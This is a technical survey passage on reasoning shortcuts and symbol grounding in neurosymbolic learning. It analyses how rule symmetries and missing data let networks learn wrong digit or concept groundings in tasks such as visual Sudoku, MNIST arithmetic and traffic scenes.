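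*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* compares the predicted digits with the true ones. On 4×4 boards, the earlier method got 32% of the digits right. A random permutation of four digits leaves one in place on average, so a network that separated the digits perfectly but named them at random would score 25% on average. With one labeled image for each digit, the new method reached 99%.

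Labeling one image of every digit provides one more label than is needed to break the symmetry. On a 4×4 board, labeling a 3 identifies all the 3s, provided that the network recognizes them as the same digit, and leaves 3! = 6 permutations of the other three digits. Labeling a second digit leaves two permutations, and labeling a third leaves only the intended one. A 4×4 board therefore needs three labeled digits, and a 9×9 board needs eight.

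Printed clues, which are given to the rules as symbols instead of images, can also reduce the ambiguity. Suppose a valid 4×4 board has a printed 3 in a row where the other cells show images of 1, 2 and 4. The network can't read any of these images as a 3 without breaking the rules. Since it must assign a different value to each of the four digits, it has to read images of 3s as 3s.

In the completion task, the labels contain the names of the digits. If the network exchanges 1s and 2s in the clues, a solver that follows the rules also exchanges them in the blank cells. This means b(π(c)) = π(b(c)), whereas a symmetry would require b(π(c)) = b(c). The solver's answers then don't match the labels, so the labels fix the name of every digit that belongs in a blank cell.

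### The SATNet dispute

The best-known attempt to learn visual Sudoku was SATNet, a neural network layer from 2019. It learns logical clauses from examples and approximately solves MAXSAT, the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible. The network had to learn both the digits and the rules of Sudoku. Its developers trained it on 9,000 puzzles with about 36 clues each and reported that it solved 63.2% of 1,000 test puzzles from images. The paper received an honorable mention for best paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning.

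In *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2020, revised 2023), Chang, Flokas and colleagues showed that the training process had leaked the labels of the clue images. SATNet outputs a digit for each of the 81 cells, and training compared every digit, including those in the clue cells, with the solution. The layer copies each clue from its input to its output, so any error in a clue cell comes from the digit reader. The comparison therefore gave the digit reader the correct label for every clue image.

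When Chang and colleagues excluded the clue cells from the comparison, SATNet solved 0% of the puzzles in both training and testing. Its score on puzzles with symbolic clues stayed at 97.6%, so it could still learn the rules. Even with the leak, 8 of their 10 training runs on images failed completely.

A symmetry does not explain this failure, because it would have left the networks' answers correct, and they got every training puzzle wrong. The labels for the blank cells contained enough information to identify the digits, but training could not use it. Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021), in *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, attribute the difficulty to learning the digits and the rules at the same time, since training can get stuck in many mismatched combinations of the two.

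Topan and colleagues solved the problem with the help of the digit symmetry. They called the version without clue labels "ungrounded" and trained their system in three stages:

1. An unsupervised network sorted the digit images into nine clusters. This separated the digits with about 96% accuracy but did not name them.
2. SATNet began learning the rules with the cluster numbers in place of digits, which is possible because the rules are the same under any renaming. To find the names, the training process compared where SATNet placed each cluster in the blank cells with where each digit appeared in the solutions. Only 22.3% of cells were right at this stage, but that was enough to find the permutation.
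3. With the permutation fixed, they trained the whole system in the ordinary way.

Topan and colleagues' final system solved 64.8% of the puzzles, including a small gain from an extra correction layer. In their tests, SATNet with leaked labels solved 66.5%, after they had fixed the problem behind most of its failed runs. Their method needed a clustering accuracy of at least about 88%, and 4 of 10 clustering runs fell short. They also confirmed that SATNet had learned the symmetry along with the rules. When they permuted the digit codes of a system trained on symbolic clues, it performed identically without retraining.

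*Learning Symmetric Rules with SATNet* (2022) assumes that the developer knows some symmetries of the rules but not the rules themselves, and it restricts SATNet to learning clauses that respect those symmetries. This version learned Sudoku more efficiently than the original and generalized better, including when an algorithm found the symmetries. The permutations that leave the digits ambiguous in the classification task therefore also make the rules easier to learn.

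Defresne, Gambardella and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Neuro-symbolic Problem Solving*, also learned visual Sudoku without labels for the clue images. Their system trains much faster because it does not run a solver during training. It uses an exact solver only to complete the test puzzles. With symbolic clues, it solved every puzzle in a hard set.

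## Wrong groundings that no symmetry explains

A rule set is rigid if its only symmetry is the relabelling that changes nothing. Adding two digits and multiplying two digits are both rigid rules. Rigid rule sets often don't determine their concepts completely. For instance, the training set of MNIST-EvenOdd allows 35 wrong readings of the digits, and 34 of them give different digits the same value, which no symmetry can do.

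### When rigid rules guarantee the meaning

A shortcut only has to produce the right labels on the training data, so it can merge two values into one or fail on combinations that never appear in training. A symmetry can do neither, because it has to be one-to-one and turn every solution into a solution.

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* acknowledges that even if the symmetry group is trivial, a relabelling outside the group may still turn one particular solution into another. Under the rule "exactly one of three bits is 1", negating the first two bits turns 100 into 010, which also satisfies the rule. But it turns 001 into 111, which doesn't, so the negation is not a symmetry.

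Rigidity does guarantee the intended grounding when the training data cover every combination of concepts and the network reads each position separately. Suppose the network gets every label right but reads 2 and 4 as the same value at some position. Replacing a 2 with a 4 there doesn't change the input to the rules, so it never changes the label. Exchanging 2 and 4 at that position is then a symmetry, which contradicts rigidity. (If the same network reads every position, it merges 2 and 4 everywhere, and exchanging them everywhere is a symmetry.) The network's reading must therefore be one-to-one. Since it also preserves every label, it is a symmetry, and under rigidity the only symmetry is the intended reading.

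If the rules are rigid, a wrong grounding can fit the training data only if some combinations of concepts are missing from the data or the network's prediction of one concept depends on the rest of the input. A trained network can also assign the wrong concepts to a single input without changing its label, even if it gets most other inputs right.

### Merged digits in MNIST-Half

MNIST-Half is the simplest benchmark with missing combinations. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues describe it in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024). It uses only the digits 0 to 4, and its 2,940 training examples contain just four sums:

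0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6.

One network reads both images. Let f(d) be the value it gives to pictures of the digit d, and suppose it can only output values from 0 to 4. The first sum requires 2f(0) = 0, so f(0) = 0, and the second then requires f(1) = 1. The other two give

f(3) = 5 − f(2) and f(4) = 6 − f(2).

Since f(4) can be at most 4, f(2) must be at least 2. That leaves three possibilities:

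| Grounding | f(0) | f(1) | f(2) | f(3) | f(4) | Third sum | Fourth sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 2 + 4 = 6 |
| 2 and 4 merged | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| 1 and 3 merged | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 4 + 2 = 6 |

Both wrong groundings assign the same value to two digits, so requiring each value to be used exactly once rules them out and leaves only the intended grounding. If the network could output all ten digits, f(2) could also be 0, 1 or 5, but each of these choices would also give two digits the same value.

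Merging is common in the arithmetic benchmarks. Takemura and colleagues counted shortcuts with and without the requirement that each value appear once. The requirement lowered the count from 2 to 0 for MNIST-Half, from 35 to 1 for MNIST-EvenOdd, and from 4 to 0 for MNIST-Math, which has four outputs. It made no difference for MNIST-XOR, whose only shortcut exchanges 0 and 1.

A grounding that merges concepts is harder to repair than one that permutes them. A few labeled images are enough to identify and undo a permutation of the digits, but if a network maps both 2 and 4 to 3, renaming its outputs cannot separate them.

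The two kinds of shortcut also behave differently during training. A symmetry leaves the loss unchanged however uncertain the network is, while a merge is only guaranteed to do so once the network is certain. Suppose a network is given images of a 2 and a 4, and for each image it gives the right value a probability of 0.9 and the value 3 a probability of 0.1. The probability of the label 6 is then 0.9 × 0.9 from the reading (2, 4) plus 0.1 × 0.1 from (3, 3), or 0.82. Now relabel the network's outputs according to the second row of the table. The reading (2, 4) becomes (3, 3), which still adds up to 6, but (3, 3) becomes (2, 2), which doesn't. The probability of the right label falls to 0.81, so the loss rises.

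### How to exclude the merged groundings

One more kind of training pair would be enough, as long as it includes a 2, 3 or 4 and isn't a known pair in reverse order. For example, a 1 and a 2 with the label 3 force f(2) = 2, and the other values follow.

Training a model to reconstruct its inputs from both concepts together does not exclude either merged grounding in MNIST-Half. Marconato and colleagues (2023) show that such training can, under suitable assumptions, force different combinations of concepts to get different readings. But the four training pairs have four different labels, so any network that predicts the labels correctly already gives them different readings. A decoder that receives both concepts can map (3, 2) back to a 2 and a 3, and (3, 3) back to a 2 and a 4. To exclude the merges, the model would have to reconstruct each image from its own concept alone.

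The way the rules are written can also exclude wrong groundings. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, use MNIST-Half as an example of biased data. They also count three possible groundings and spell out the one that merges 2 and 4. However, the logic program they print for the task requires specific digits as well as the correct sum. Its rule for the label 5 accepts only (2, 3), and its rule for the label 6 accepts only (2, 4), which excludes both merged groundings.

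### Zero or 100 percent unexplained

Whether a symmetry explains the merged groundings depends on the scope. A single permutation of the values can't turn the intended grounding into either of the others, because a permutation never makes two different values equal. It also can't turn one merged grounding into the other, because the first gives 1 and 3 different values and the second gives them the same value. So each grounding is its own orbit, and the unexplained share is 100%.

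Xu's scope allows a separate permutation for each position, which here means each digit that an image can show. One set of exchanges swaps the values 2 and 3 for pictures of a 2 or a 3, and swaps 3 and 4 for pictures of a 4. This turns the intended grounding into the one that merges 2 and 4, and leaves the third grounding unchanged. A similar set of exchanges connects the intended grounding with the third. All three are therefore in one orbit, and Xu reports an unexplained share of 0%.

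The 0% is correct for the list of solutions, but it is of little help in judging what you could do with a trained network. Applying these permutations to the network's outputs would require knowing which digit each image shows, which is what the network was supposed to predict. The shared scope is a better fit for a single network that reads digits, and under that scope no symmetry explains either shortcut.

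### When the product is zero

Multiplication determines every digit if all pairs occur in training, but a single product can leave a lot open. The product of two digits is 0 if at least one of them is 0. This gives 10 + 10 − 1 = 19 pairs, which fall into three orbits even if each position has its own permutation:

- the pair (0, 0)
- the 9 pairs with a 0 only in the first position
- the 9 pairs with a 0 only in the second position

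The proof relies on how often each value occurs. In the first position, 0 occurs in 10 of the 19 solutions, and every other digit occurs in only one, paired with 0. A symmetry rearranges the solutions, so it must send 0 to a value that also occurs in 10 of them, and only 0 does. The same is true in the second position. Both permutations therefore keep 0 in place, so every pair stays in its group. Within each group of nine, permuting the nonzero digits can take any pair to any other.

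The 19 solutions form 19 × 18 / 2 = 171 pairs. Each of the two groups of nine is an orbit containing 36 pairs, so symmetry explains 72 pairs and leaves 99 unexplained (57.89%). If the network could also exchange the two positions, the two groups would merge into one orbit, and only the 18 pairs that involve (0, 0) would remain unexplained (10.53%).

Suppose the images show a 0 and a 7, so the label is their product, 0. If the network reads the 7 as a 3, a symmetry of this label explains the error, but no symmetry explains reading the 7 as a 0. Trained networks make both errors. Neither changes the product here, although a network that always misread 7s would get other products wrong.

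The other products differ because each factor determines its partner. For the product 12, the solutions are (2, 6), (3, 4), (4, 3) and (6, 2). Swapping 2 and 3 in the first position and 6 and 4 in the second exchanges the first two solutions and leaves the last two unchanged. The same method works for any two solutions, so all the solutions form one orbit. Xu proves a general version that also covers sums and the rule for CLE4EVR.

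This method needs a separate permutation for each position. A shared permutation can't turn two equal digits into two different ones, so for the product 4 it can't turn (2, 2) into (1, 4). Xu finds that 13 of the 49 sums and products with more than one solution have several orbits when the positions share a permutation: the even sums from 2 to 16 and the products 0, 4, 9, 16 and 36.

### A count that symmetries preserve

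The argument about zero works for any rule. A symmetry that replaces value v with w at position i turns each solution with v there into one with w there, and its inverse turns them back. Both values must therefore occur at that position in the same number of solutions. If the numbers differ, no symmetry can replace one value with the other there, and the solutions can't form a single orbit.

You can often check this without computing the symmetry group. If a car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light, three combinations mean "stop": a pedestrian alone, a red light alone, or both. A pedestrian is present in two of them and absent in the third, so negations can't connect all three.

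However, equal counts do not prove that there is only one orbit. In the Kandinsky rule, each shape occurs in 54 of the 162 solutions at every position, but there are six orbits.

### Two inequalities

The product rule has a special value, zero, but a rule can have several orbits even if it treats all values alike. Let a, b and c each take one of three values, and require that

a ≠ b and a ≠ c.

You can think of coloring a map with three colors, where country a borders both b and c, but b and c don't border each other. There are three choices for a, and then two each for b and c, so there are 12 solutions. Every value occurs in four of them at every position, so the counts reveal nothing. But b and c are equal in six solutions and different in the other six, and no symmetry connects the two groups:

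1. Take a symmetry with a separate permutation for each position, and call the permutations α, β and γ.
2. Suppose a has the value u. The rule allows b to have either of the other two values, so α(u) must differ from what β makes of each of them.
3. The only value left for α(u) is β(u). This is true for every u, so α = β.
4. The same argument for a and c shows that α = γ, so all three positions have the same permutation.
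5. A single permutation keeps equal values equal and different values different. It therefore can't turn a solution with b = c into one with b ≠ c.

All six permutations of the values are symmetries, and they connect the solutions within each group, so the rule has two orbits of six solutions. Of the 66 pairs of solutions, 36 (54.55%) lie in different orbits, so no symmetry explains them.

This is the smallest example of its kind. With only two values, b and c would both have to take the value that a doesn't, so they would always be equal.

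Xu found the example in a random search of 4,000 rules and then proved that it holds. It shows that a rule can have more than one orbit even if it only joins conditions with "and". Rules with an "or" can also have a single orbit, as 349 of 579 did in one of Xu's random searches.

### A survey of rule families

Xu also tested how well the form of a rule predicts whether its solutions form one orbit. The survey covers eight families of rules and 15 predictions, of which 13 were correct. Each position could have its own permutation:

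| Rule family | Correct predictions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Half | 1 of 1 | One orbit |
| Sum of two digits | 1 of 1 | One orbit for each of 17 sums |
| Sum of two even digits | 1 of 1 | One orbit for each of 7 sums |
| Product of two digits | 1 of 1 | One orbit for 31 products, three orbits for 0 |
| Digit pairs in three defined classes and a class for the rest | 4 of 4 | One orbit for each defined class, several for the rest (79.43% unexplained) |
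| Random logic formulas | 1 of 1 | Several orbits for all 36 (94.55% unexplained on average) |
| Latin squares and Sudoku | 3 of 3 | Several orbits for each of three grids |
| CLEVR-Hans3 | 1 of 3 | One orbit for two classes, four orbits for the third |

The score of 13 out of 15 isn't a success rate for rules in general, because Xu chose the families and the predictions differ greatly in size. One covers 17 sums, and another covers a single grid. Some predictions were also close to certain in advance, since a 4×4 Sudoku, for example, has far more solutions than symmetries. Xu recorded each prediction in the script that tests it, but no independent timestamp shows that the prediction came first.

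The two wrong predictions, both for CLEVR-Hans3, refute the guess that "or" always produces several orbits. A survey could not have proved this guess, however many cases agreed with it.

All 36 random formulas agree, but this adds little evidence because rules with yes-or-no concepts rarely have a single orbit. The average unexplained share, 94.55%, is slightly more informative. A formula with several solutions has a share of exactly 100% if its only negation symmetry is the identity, so at least some of the formulas had another symmetry. Xu generated them with a program that follows MNLogic's procedure but doesn't reproduce its generator exactly, so the average may not apply to MNLogic's own formulas.

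The percentages for individual rules are exact because Xu computed them from complete lists of solutions. They don't measure how often the rules that engineers write have several orbits, because most of the families come from benchmarks or puzzles. They also weight every pair of solutions equally, although a trained network may reach some solutions often and others never.

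## Which of the permitted groundings training reaches

A symmetry shows which groundings have the same loss, but a trained network learns only one of them. If symmetries map the groundings to each other, the random starting weights determine which one the network learns. Otherwise the outcome also depends on the network and the training method, and several experiments suggest that training favors groundings that use few concept values.

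### Equal chances within an orbit

Suppose that a digit reader has one output unit for each value, and that the starting weights of these units are independent random draws from the same distribution, as is usual. Take any symmetry that permutes the values, and compare two training runs on the same examples in the same order:

1. The second run starts with the same weights as the first, but the output units trade places as the symmetry prescribes. Both starting points are equally likely.
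2. The second network is a relabelled copy of the first, so it has the same loss. Its gradients are also the same, except that they belong to the relabelled units.
3. Each training step therefore preserves the relation between the two networks, and the second is still a relabelled copy at the end.

For every run that ends with the intended grounding, each symmetry in the group gives an equally likely run that ends with the relabelled grounding. If the group has g members and every concept value occurs in the data, training therefore reaches the intended grounding with probability at most 1/g.

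For the XOR of two bits, the chance that training reaches the intended grounding is at most one half. This fits the results of van Krieken and colleagues, who found the negated reading in 11 of 20 runs. If the label only records whether two digits are equal, the chance is at most 1 in 3,628,800. The argument also applies to swapping whole concepts if one network outputs them all. For example, if a car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light, such a network has at most an even chance of learning which is which.

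One published result doesn't fit this well. Marconato and colleagues trained networks on the products in MNIST-AddMul, where the only labels are 0 and 3. Swapping 1 and 3 preserves both labels, so about half the runs should learn the swap. But the concept scores of ten runs with the same method differed by only a fraction of a point, and the best run had learned the swap. Ten independent runs would rarely all agree, so perhaps these didn't start from independent random weights.

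The argument does not cover groundings in different orbits. For those, you have to look at what trained networks do.

### One network for the whole input

The first systematic counts come from the same 2023 paper. Marconato and colleagues used two tasks whose training sets contain every combination of concepts: the XOR of three bits, which the network receives directly, and the sum of two handwritten digits. They tested three methods: DeepProbLog, which adds up the probabilities of all combinations that lead to a label, the semantic loss, and Logic Tensor Networks. For each method, they kept training new networks until 30 had a likelihood of at least 0.95, and then checked how many had learned a shortcut:

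| Task and network | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR, all bits together | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sum, both digits together | 96.7% | 82.9% | 100% |
| Either task, each bit or digit separately | 0% | 0% | 0% |

(No number of runs out of 30 gives 82.9%, so that figure must rest on a different total.)

The last row follows from the rules, because with a shared reader only the intended grounding gets every label right. A fully accurate network must therefore have learned that grounding.

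In the second row, about 5 × 10^78 maps give the right sum for every pair, and only one of them is the intended map. If training picked a map at random, it would almost never reach the intended one, yet DeepProbLog reached it in one run out of 30. This is probably because a convolutional network applies the same filters to both halves of the picture, which makes it easier to treat the two digits alike than to learn a separate answer for each pair. So the number of permitted groundings can greatly overstate how likely a shortcut is, although most runs here still ended in one.

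### A preference for few values

MNIST-EvenOdd allows a closer look, because its 16 training pairs leave a shared digit reader only 36 readings. Marconato and colleagues trained ten networks with each method and chose the training settings by label score, as a developer without concept labels would have to. They measured labels and concepts with the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms and is 100 at best:

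| Method | Label score | Concept score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| Semantic loss | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1 | 0.3 |

The networks got almost no digits right. Any wrong reading of the even digits mislabels all five, and the same is true of the odd digits, so both halves must have been wrong in nearly every run. But 11 of the 36 readings are correct on at least one half. If each run picked one of the 36 at random, the probability of ten runs with no correct half would be about 3%.

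The confusion matrices, which come from the runs with the best label scores, show where the networks went instead. With DeepProbLog and with Logic Tensor Networks, the network used only three digit values. Just two of the 36 readings do that. One of them uses 2, 4 and 6:

| Digit shown | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value assigned | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

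The other uses 3, 5 and 7. Neither is the wrong reading that comes from a symmetry, which uses all ten values.

Bortolotti and colleagues repeated the task for rsbench with ten new runs per method and measured concept collapse, the share of concept values that the network never outputs. The 36 readings use 6.2 values on average, so choosing among them at random would give a collapse of about 0.38. DeepProbLog had a collapse of 0.61, which means it used about four values, and a label score of 0.94 out of 1. Logic Tensor Networks had a collapse of 0.70, which means they used three values, but their label score was only 0.66, so many of those networks had not solved the task.

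In their 2025 paper on learned rules, Bortolotti and colleagues attribute collapse to simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simpler functions first. Their own evidence for this is mixed. They trained DeepProbLog to predict whether the sum of two digits is odd, and got a label score of 0.99, a concept score of 0.43 and a collapse of 0.36. The concept score is computed after the best possible renaming of the outputs, so networks that had only permuted the digits would have scored close to 1. These networks must therefore have merged digits. But nearly all of the 19,531,250 permitted readings merge digits. A reading chosen from them at random would use 6.7 values on average, for a collapse of 0.33. DeepProbLog's collapse is close to that, so it doesn't show a preference for few values.

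The clearer evidence comes from models that also had to learn the parity rule. Two of them had a collapse of 0.80, which means they used two values for all ten digits, the minimum needed to solve the task.

### Pictures and traffic scenes

The same gap between labels and concepts appears in tasks with more complex images. These are results for DeepProbLog with the correct rules, averaged over repeated runs. The first two rows come from the rsbench paper and the last two from the 2025 paper:

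| Task | Label score | Concept score | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kand-Logic, pictures of colored shapes | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| SDD-OIA, computer-generated traffic scenes | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| A version of CLEVR with 2 to 4 objects | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Sum of two digits | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The sum is the control. Its rule allows only the intended grounding for a shared reader, and the networks reached it.

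Training doesn't always lead to collapse. On Kand-Logic, Logic Tensor Networks used essentially all the concept values, but the concepts were mostly wrong, with a concept score of only 0.35.

Bortolotti and colleagues used SDD-OIA to measure how much wrong concepts lower label scores when the rules change. They kept the trained networks and switched to rules for an emergency vehicle, which may cross red lights. The label score fell from 0.80 to 0.62 for DeepProbLog and from 0.82 to 0.72 for Logic Tensor Networks.

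For real dashcam pictures, the main source is the BDD-OIA experiment by Marconato and colleagues. Over ten runs, DeepProbLog averaged a label score of 71.4 and a concept score of 39.4 out of 100. Even networks trained with labels for all 21 concepts reached a concept score of only about 60, because the pictures are hard and some annotations are poor, especially for left turns. Missing concept labels therefore account for roughly 20 of the 60 points by which DeepProbLog fell short of a perfect concept score.

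Adding concept labels to DeepProbLog's training lowered its action-prediction score from 71.4 to 68.2. Without those labels, the network learned worse concepts but predicted the actions slightly better under the same rules. A developer who picks the model with the best action-prediction score would therefore pick the one with the worse concepts.

These results do not measure how often a network mistakes pedestrians for red lights. The BDD-OIA confusion matrices compare whole combinations of concepts, and for some actions the network collapsed, assigning the same combination to every scene. Collapse might include reporting a red light whenever there is a pedestrian, but it does not swap the two concepts, and no symmetry produces it.

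### Sums and products with every pair

In most of these tasks, the rule or the training set permits a wrong grounding. Xu tested two rules that don't permit one, the sum and the product of two digits, with randomly chosen training pairs. Any wrong reading that still gives the right label must therefore be an error on a particular input rather than a wrong grounding.

For each rule, Xu trained ten networks with different random seeds. A small convolutional network read both images separately and learned only from the sums or products of 6,000 pairs. Xu then tested each network on the same 2,000 new pairs, with 20 examples of each of the 100 digit combinations. That makes 20,000 evaluations per rule. In a second version of the experiment, each position had its own network:

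| Rule | Networks | Both digits right | Wrong digits, right label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | One shared | 19,353 | 0 | 647 |
| Product | One shared | 19,398 | 94 | 508 |
| Sum | Two separate | 19,312 | 1 | 687 |
| Product | Two separate | 19,264 | 101 | 635 |

All 94 hidden errors of the shared networks and all 101 of the separate networks occurred where the product is 0. In the one hidden error in a sum, a network read a 2 and a 7 as a 7 and a 2.

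The lack of hidden errors in the sums is not very surprising. The networks misread about 1.6% of the images, so if errors are independent, both digits should be wrong in about five of the 20,000 pairs. The sum is still correct only if the two errors cancel exactly, which happens about one time in nine even in favorable cases, so the expected number of hidden errors is less than one. A product of 0 can hide a single error, because if one image shows a 0 and the network recognizes it, the product is 0 however the network reads the other digit.

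In 66 of the 94 errors (70.2%), the predicted pair was in the orbit of the true pair, as when a network classified a 0 and a 1 as a 0 and a 3. In 26 others, the network classified the nonzero digit as a second 0. In the last two, both digits were 0 and the network misclassified one of them. The proportions were almost the same with separate networks, where the predicted pair was in the orbit in 72 errors and the nonzero digit was classified as a 0 in 29.

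The zero also explains which ambiguities led to no hidden errors. If both positions share a permutation, 13 sums and products have solutions in more than one orbit. Twelve of these produced no hidden errors in 12,000 evaluations with the shared networks. All the hidden errors came from the thirteenth, the product 0. The orbits show what kinds of hidden error are possible, but not on which sums and products a network will make them.

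### Why the labels don't correct a digit next to a zero

Xu explains the errors at zero through the loss. Let p be the probability that the network reads the first image as 0, and q the same for the second. The product is 0 unless both digits are nonzero, so

P(product is 0) = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q).

Suppose the images show a 0 and a 7, and the network already recognizes the 0 with probability p = 0.99. The probability of the right label is then at least 0.99, however the network reads the 7. Its derivative with respect to q, the probability that the network reads the second image as a 0, is 1 − p = 0.01, so training hardly changes the reading of that image. Moving probability from 7 to 3 has no effect on the label's probability. If the first image showed a 1 instead, the label would be 7, and the network would have to read the second image correctly.

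The small gradient that remains points the wrong way, because raising q raises the probability of the label 0. This might be why 28% of the misread digits (26 of 92) became zeros, when an even spread over the nine other values would give 11%. But some digits also look more like a 0 than others, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

Two further tests by Xu suggest that the missing gradient matters little in practice. The first penalized uncertain readings of the digit next to a zero, which left 95 hidden errors, compared with 93 without the penalty. This was a weak test, because the penalty doesn't indicate which digit is right. The second gave the network the true digits for a quarter of these pairs, but there were still 101 errors, compared with 94 without them. A product of 0 can't teach the network to read the other digit, but each digit appears next to a nonzero digit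 in 90% of its pairs, and the network probably learns to read it from those labels.

### Moving the zero

If zero's special role in multiplication causes the errors, giving that role to another digit should move the errors to that digit. Xu changed the multiplication rule by first adding 3 to each digit and dropping the tens, so that 7 becomes 0, and then renaming the results to match. Under the new rule, 7 combined with any digit gives 7, just as 0 times any digit gives 0. Ten retrained networks made 33 hidden errors, all where the result is 7. This is good evidence that the errors come from the structure of the rule rather than the shape of a handwritten 0.

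It is less clear whether training adds errors of its own. To test this, Xu simulated networks that misread each digit as often as the real ones did, but independently of the other digit. In the simulation, 99.9% of the hidden errors occurred at zero, so training isn't needed to explain their location. But the real networks made 9.4 hidden errors per seed, compared with 6.2 in the simulation. They made more for all ten seeds, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference was 2.3 to 4.2. Xu suggests that training may have coordinated the errors in the two positions, but acknowledges that the data don't prove it.

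A shared network reads each image separately, so its reading of a 7 can't depend on whether the other image shows a 0. The excess must therefore come from the particular images that were paired with zeros in the test set. Only 360 test pairs combined a zero with a nonzero digit, and all ten networks were tested on the same ones. A few hard images among them would raise the count for every seed, and a confidence interval based on differences between seeds would not reveal this. The experiment with the moved zero fits this explanation, since the images next to 7s produced only 3.3 hidden errors per seed, although the networks trained on the new rule may also have been more accurate overall. Testing the same networks on newly drawn pairs would show whether this explanation is right.

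These errors differ from a shortcut, in which a network learns a wrong grounding. The networks had learned what a 7 looks like but occasionally misread an image, and the mistake happened to satisfy the rule. Better digit recognition would remove most of these errors, but it would not correct a network that consistently reads 2 as 4.

### CLE4EVR with synthetic perception

Xu's experiment with the CLE4EVR rule used random vectors instead of pictures, with enough noise added to make errors frequent. The networks learned only whether the two objects matched. Ten of the 20 networks had one reader per attribute, and the other ten had one per position. Xu tested each network on 1,500 scenes with matching objects, and together they made 20,223 errors that preserved the label.

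All of these errors lay in the true orbit, which was inevitable because the 12 matching combinations form a single orbit. Even random guesses would have produced no exceptions, so the result is a check on Xu's software and not a test of the theory.

Errors make up about two thirds of the 30,000 readings, compared with 0.5% for products. Noise is one reason, but the rule also has 24 symmetries. If the output units start out alike, each network has at most a 1 in 24 chance of learning the intended names, so at most one of the 20 should. Many of the errors were therefore probably fixed misreadings, such as a network that always calls one color by the other's name. Xu sorted the errors by orbit, which doesn't distinguish fixed misreadings from slips caused by noise.

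### Does pretrained perception help?

Most of these networks started from random weights and learned small tasks. Developers now often start with a network already trained to recognize objects, and such a network might be more likely to learn the intended concepts.

In the BDD-OIA experiment, Marconato and colleagues gave DeepProbLog features from an object detector pretrained on ordinary photographs and then on street scenes. The features probably separated pedestrians from traffic lights quite well, but the concept score was still 39.4. Without a comparable run on untrained features, we cannot tell how much the pretraining helped.

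Bortolotti and colleagues tested CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, as a source of features. Its label scores were 0.99 on Kand-Logic and 0.90 on SDD-OIA, and its concept scores were 0.32 and 0.43 respectively. But this system had no rule layer, so they had to extract the concepts from its internal activations afterwards, with a method that can add noise. The low concept scores therefore don't show how a pretrained network would behave when it has to satisfy rules.

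A network whose pretrained features already distinguish 2s from 4s may be less likely to merge them by giving both the same value. But if developers add a new output layer with random weights, its units are still interchangeable at the start, so the argument about equal chances still applies and every grounding in an orbit remains equally likely, however good the features are. Pretraining can favor the intended grounding in an orbit only if it also connects the features to the names.

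*Right for the Right Reasons: Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts via Prototypical Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) describes networks that classify an input by comparing it with prototypes built from a small set of examples of each concept. It reports that this avoided shortcuts on MNIST-EvenOdd, Kand-Logic and BDD-OIA, usually without lowering the label scores. Artificially varying the examples made little further difference. Because the examples come with concept names, the results don't show that good perception alone would have been enough.

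## Testing a rule set for symmetries before training

Whether a rule set permits a wrong grounding doesn't depend on the network's weights, so developers can test for this before training. The fastest test is to swap two values and see whether the rules still hold.

### Exchanging two values

The swap test, based on the framework of *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, assumes that there are as many values as network outputs and that the intended grounding uses each value once. The test exchanges two values everywhere in the intended grounding and checks whether the rules still hold. If they do, the rules permit at least two groundings.

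If the intended grounding is the only one-to-one grounding that satisfies the rules, it must pass this test for every pair of values. The intended grounding uses every value, so exchanging any two values s and t changes the output that had s and the output that had t. The result is a different one-to-one grounding, so it must break a rule.

There are k(k − 1)/2 ways to exchange two of k values, or 45 for ten digits. MNIST-Half, which has one output for each digit from 0 to 4, passes all ten tests. For example, exchanging 2 and 3 keeps the sum 3 + 2 = 5 but changes 2 + 4 = 6 into 3 + 4 = 7. The earlier example with four outputs fails because exchanging 1 and 2 leaves both of its sums at 3.

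Strictly speaking, Takemura and colleagues require every valid grounding to pass, not just the intended one. But checking them all would require a list of the valid groundings, and that list would already show whether there is more than one.

### Three outputs in a circle

A rule set can pass every swap test and still be ambiguous. In a counterexample from Takemura and colleagues, the outputs n0, n1 and n2 take values from 0 to 2, and each is the successor of the one before:

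n1 = n0 + 1 and n2 = n1 + 1, both modulo 3, so that 0 follows 2.

The intended grounding is (0, 1, 2). All three exchanges break the first rule:

| Values exchanged | Result | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | (1, 0, 2) | n1 should be 2 |
| 0 and 2 | (2, 1, 0) | n1 should be 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0, 2, 1) | n1 should be 1 |

But the rules don't determine where the counting starts. If n0 is 1, the other outputs are 2 and 0, and if n0 is 2, they are 0 and 1. These two additional groundings, (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1), also pass every swap test. Adding 1 to each value modulo 3 turns each grounding into the next, so all three form one orbit. This rotation changes all three values, while an exchange changes only two.

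Larger circles behave the same way. With ten outputs and successors modulo 10, all 45 pairwise exchanges fail, yet ten groundings remain. MNIST-EvenOdd also passes the test although it is ambiguous. Its only wrong one-to-one reading adds 5 to every digit modulo 10, which exchanges 0 with 5, 1 with 6, and so on. Any one of these five exchanges alone breaks a sum.

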